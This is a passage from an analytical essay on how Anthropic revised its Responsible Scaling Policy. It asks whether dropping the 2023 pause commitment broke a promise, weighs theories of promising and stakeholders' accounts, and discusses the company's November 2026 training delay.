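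| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds thresholds, and drops a promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause, and adds risk reports, a roadmap of goals and promises that depend on what rivals do |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause |
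| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research, and promises unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2.

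In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to stop people from stealing a model. The standard had explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very skilled employees under a government's control. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Later that month, it switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It explained that biological misuse at this level would involve many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. This is a safety reason, and Anthropic published it along with a marked-up text. But because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, people can reasonably ask whether it could have met the old one.

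In version 3.0, Anthropic was fairly open about what it was giving up. It wrote that the old policy had committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whether or not its rivals did the same. It now promised a delay only if it was clearly ahead or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards. In the current version, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which commits it only to considering a pause.

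### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

The 2023 pledge does well on the checks that distinguish a promise from a goal or a forecast. Its verb is "commit", the act is definite, and Anthropic published the document containing it as company policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government policy, called the commitment to pause perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy. In May 2025 Anthropic still described that policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

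Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. Habryka had been complaining that Anthropic was breaking what he saw as an earlier promise not to push forward the state of the art. By his account, the employees said that any such promise was vague, while the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Employees usually can't bind a company in conversation, but these employees were repeating what Anthropic had published, and their remarks are good evidence of how a reasonable reader would have understood the policy.

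Holden Karnofsky has a different account of what the policy was for. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and worked on the 2026 rewrite. Speaking for himself and not the company, he says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted these policies to push companies into building safeguards faster, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He also says that his writing on such commitments has generally discussed escape clauses, as METR's first description of the idea did. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he is an interested witness, though a well-informed one.)

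A company can promise something that isn't its goal. A pizza shop that offers a free pizza whenever a delivery takes more than half an hour wants its drivers to hurry. It doesn't want to give pizzas away, but it still owes one to the customer who waited forty minutes. Anthropic could likewise have promised to pause even if it hoped never to do so.

Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause on its own, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He says he wishes the first policy hadn't given that impression so strongly. Since the test is how a reasonable reader would have understood the words, his concession nearly settles what Anthropic promised. Habryka objects that the other employees never mentioned a condition about rivals, but he has no complaint about what Karnofsky told him.

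Critics have also quoted an old remark by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as evidence that the company had promised to pause. Hubinger answers that they misread it. He was responding to a complaint that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and he replied that the text did. He had not said that Anthropic would never change it. He now thinks that such policies depended heavily on governments turning them into law, which he considers extremely unlikely, and that version 3.0 relies on transparency instead.

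Hubinger's correction is fair, and nobody should cite him as having guaranteed that the commitment would last. But it doesn't help Anthropic much, because if the text made clear when the company would pause, the promise was definite.

Habryka replied that the text can't have made this clear, because a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders would still think it was a good idea. He argues that if a company can change a commitment at any time, it hasn't committed to anything, which is the problem of the illusory promise. If he is right, Anthropic didn't break a promise in 2026, because it had never made one, and its fault was calling the policy a commitment for more than two years. Critics have to choose between that complaint and the complaint that Anthropic broke its word.

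Under the middle reading of amendment clauses, a company may revise the details of a pledge but not remove its core, which makes the second complaint the better one. A reader told to expect "course corrections" would expect new tests, redrawn levels and different safeguards. Karnofsky says he expected much more than that, because other big projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and he may well have. But Anthropic had warned readers only that the framework would evolve, not that it might lose the part the company had singled out as perhaps the most notable.

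### Who held the promise, and whether they gave it up

The clearest promisees are people who cared about the pledge, asked about it and received an assurance. Habryka is one, and so is any job candidate whose recruiter pointed to the policy. The British government has a weaker claim, because Anthropic told it that the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy, which sounds more like a report than a promise. In Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that "we owe the public an honest accounting" of its work. She acknowledged a duty to explain, but not a duty to pause.

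None of these people appears to have released the company. Karnofsky collected private feedback on previews of the new policy, but commenting on a draft isn't consent, and even if the reviewers had consented, they could have given up only their own claims. An employee who welcomed the rewrite and said so may have released Anthropic from what it owed her, but not from what it owed Habryka. Anthropic's own board couldn't release the company by approving the change.

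Anthropic also couldn't rewrite its own policy to end its Seoul pledge to hold back models that are too risky. It may change the risk thresholds it set for itself under that pledge. But version 3.0 of the policy doesn't name any level of risk at which Anthropic will stop regardless of what its rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with the pledge.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

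This is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but a weaker one to drop what was supposed to happen when a model crossed them, because Anthropic says it put the safeguards in place when it was unsure. The difficulty was also not a surprise, since Anthropic had compared the scheme to "building the airplane while flying it" in 2023.

Anthropic complains that governments have done too little. It had hoped they would see the dangers and coordinate by the time models reached the higher levels, but politicians turned to competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky points out that the first policy appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were close to their peak. His disappointment is understandable, but a promisor's hope about what others will do isn't a condition of the promise unless the promisor makes it one. Governments have also made some rules. Anthropic itself says policies like its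 own helped to inform those in California, New York and the European Union. One critic asked why the EU code wasn't enough, since companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable.

The most important reason is that one company can't build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of their models crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then unless Anthropic paused, potentially for years, or prioritised security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

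This shows that the safeguards were unachievable, but Anthropic could still have kept its promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Similarly, a man who promises not to drive until a garage has fixed his brakes is still bound by that promise if the garage says it can't fix them.

So the case for withdrawing depends on whether pausing would have been a mistake. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused alone in the political climate of early 2026 would have looked deluded and encouraged its rivals. These are serious arguments, but Anthropic also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", so by its own account it gave up the promise before the danger it feared had appeared. Karnofsky says that keeping the old policy until the company needed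 to invoke its escape clause wouldn't obviously have been wrong, though he leans against it.

Anthropic had also rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The footnote is about measuring a model's risk, not about when to pause, but it would have given readers the impression that Anthropic would not treat a rival's carelessness as an excuse.

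The timing also counts against the company. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a detailed case that Anthropic had contained the risk of models pursuing their own goals. It would not have required a pause, but harder requirements came next. Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels, which was more honest than deleting the requirement once a pause was due. Still, a promise to pause is only worth having when a pause would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as that time approached. OpenAI's plan to rewrite its own halt requirement deserves the same suspicion.

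Anthropic had good reasons to revise much of its policy and a respectable argument for asking to be released from the rest. It didn't have an excuse, because nothing prevented it from keeping its word. If it was right that a pause would do more harm than good, it was like the person in Owens's example who gives the promised drug to a larger group of patients. It may have done the right thing, but it owed an apology to the people it made the promise to.

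### Who relied on the policy

One critic of the rewrite wrote that many people had relied on the commitment and made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom and who made important plans as a result. He couldn't recall coming across a case first-hand.

His question is reasonable, and a court would ask much the same one. But the lack of public examples is weak evidence that nobody relied on the policy. Someone who still works at Anthropic has little reason to announce that she took the job because of a promise her employer has dropped, and someone who turned down a job elsewhere may have told nobody why.

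Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has since provided some evidence. In his November essay, he wrote that many of the company's recruits joined "because we were known for some responsible or positive practice X". He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. He doesn't say how often X was the commitment to pause. But Anthropic recruits on its reputation for responsible practices and asks recruits to say that this is why they joined, so it can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee a recruit relying on the pause commitment, which it had called perhaps the most notable practice.

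Habryka describes a larger kind of reliance. He says that around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between campaigning for governments to slow it down and working on tests and commitments that would make companies slow down when their models became dangerous. Most of the community's resources, he says, went into the tests and commitments. Another participant thought this was overstated, because many people had worked on technical safety research instead. Even if Habryka is right, Anthropic's policy was only one reason among several, and nobody can say how much a campaign would have achieved. A court would find this claim as hard to assess as the one from the legislator who held back her bill. The loss may still be the largest, because a bill can be reintroduced but the community can't get those years back.

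### How good the notice was

Anthropic published version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and it took effect the same day.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date in advance? | No | The old commitment ended on the day of the announcement |
| Would the people affected see it? | Partly | The company announced the new version prominently, but the announcement never uses the word "pause" |
| Old and new text together? | Partly | The old versions are online, but Anthropic's version history links to no marked-up comparison for 3.0 |
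| Real reasons, open to challenge? | Yes | The announcement explains at length what worked and what didn't |
| Whom it consulted, and who objected? | No | The announcement doesn't say |
| Leaves alone what people did under the old promise? | Partly | Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but offered nothing to staff who had joined because of the pledge |
| Help for people who relied on it? | No | The announcement offers none |
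| What replaces it? | Yes | Risk reports, a roadmap and promises that depend on rivals |

Anthropic deserves a good deal of credit for the reasons it published. It wrote a frank review of its own policy, whereas Google didn't mention its deleted weapons pledge at all when it changed its AI Principles. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* has since provided a useful record by preserving the original wording of goals the company has completed or changed. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways round Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reports that it finished this in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target.

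Anthropic's record of changes is good, but it strangely lacks a comparison for version 3.0. Anthropic provides marked-up texts for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which make much smaller changes. Version 3.0 was such a thorough rewrite that a marked-up text might be nearly all crossings-out, but a short list of the commitments it removed would have been enough.

The lack of advance notice is the most serious failure, because Anthropic had plenty of time to give it. Karnofsky says he first pushed for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. During that year, people kept joining the company and reading that its policy was a public commitment. Anthropic didn't need to announce every idea one of its advisers had, but once it thought the change was likely, it could have published a proposal and invited objections. Karnofsky considered the change urgent because the old policy was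 distorting the company's safety work as staff prepared for standards he thought they couldn't meet. Anthropic could have stopped that work and still given the public three months' warning. It wasn't yet due to pause, so keeping the promise for those months would probably have been little burden.

### What each theory of promising implies

If promises give other people authority over what the promisor does, as Owens and Shiffrin think, Anthropic broke a promise. It chose the word "commit", and the people who received that authority hadn't released Anthropic. Habryka doubted the commitment from early on, but Shiffrin would still count him as a promisee.

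Scanlon's Principle F may exclude Habryka because of those doubts, but it covers a recruit who wanted the assurance, received it and believed it. Scanlon would also ask whether Anthropic had a special justification for withdrawing. The argument about careless rivals could justify withdrawing in a real emergency, but it is much less convincing for a situation that the company said hadn't arisen.

De Kenessey would find that Anthropic needed agreement to drop its pause commitment but only announced a decision. Gilbert would probably also find a breach, but towards fewer people, because she requires both sides to have expressed a readiness to take part. Staff who joined to carry out the policy fit that requirement better than people who read about it.

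The answer is least certain for Hume and Rawls, because they would look at the customs that have grown up around such policies. Companies revise them often, and a defender of Anthropic could say that everyone involved knows this. But Anthropic gained recruits and goodwill from its reputation for binding itself. A follower of Rawls would probably think it unfair to keep those benefits and drop the commitment just as it was about to become a burden.

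On all four accounts, Anthropic may therefore have wronged somebody, though only the first three strongly support that conclusion. None implies that it wronged everyone on earth.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic slowed down even after dropping its pause commitment. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic was doing so. Eadicicco described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company had put off the initial stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it.

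Anthropic is using the time to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

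As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's current policy didn't require the delay. Ortutay reports that Amodei said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic doesn't seem to be clearly ahead. It also hasn't claimed that all its close rivals have strong safeguards.

The old policy might have required Anthropic to pause. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, relays a claim that Anthropic's share-sale filing now says the company has met its own threshold for greatly accelerated AI development. The claim is third-hand, and Anthropic has redefined the threshold since February. But if it is right, Anthropic has reached roughly the point at which, by Karnofsky's account, people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves. If the company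 lacked that protection, it would have had to pause until the protection was in place.

A voluntary pause is different from one that is owed, even if the two look the same from outside. Suppose Maya tells Tom on Thursday that she is no longer promising anything, and on Friday she collects his father anyway. Tom has reason to be glad, but he couldn't plan on it, and Maya would be wrong to call it a favour, because he had never released her. If Anthropic's 2023 promise still binds it, the November delay is part of what it owes, and the delay should continue until the safeguards are in place. Otherwise, Anthropic can resume training whenever it likes. In neither case has the company restored the commitment, because it still decides for itself when to stop and for how long.

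Amodei may have made a small new promise when he announced the delay. According to Ortutay, he said that the delay will be extended if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Nolan reports the word as "could" instead of "will", which would leave him free to resume regardless. Even with "will", the promise depends on the company's own satisfaction, so outsiders should ask in January what progress it wanted and whether it made that progress. Amodei also writes in his essay that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This sounds like a commitment to pause, but again only Anthropic can say whether the condition has been met.

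The delay weakens one argument for dropping the pledge, that a leading company would lose too much by slowing down alone. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But six weeks is much shorter than the years Karnofsky feared, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. The old commitment was supposed to let people know in advance which to expect.
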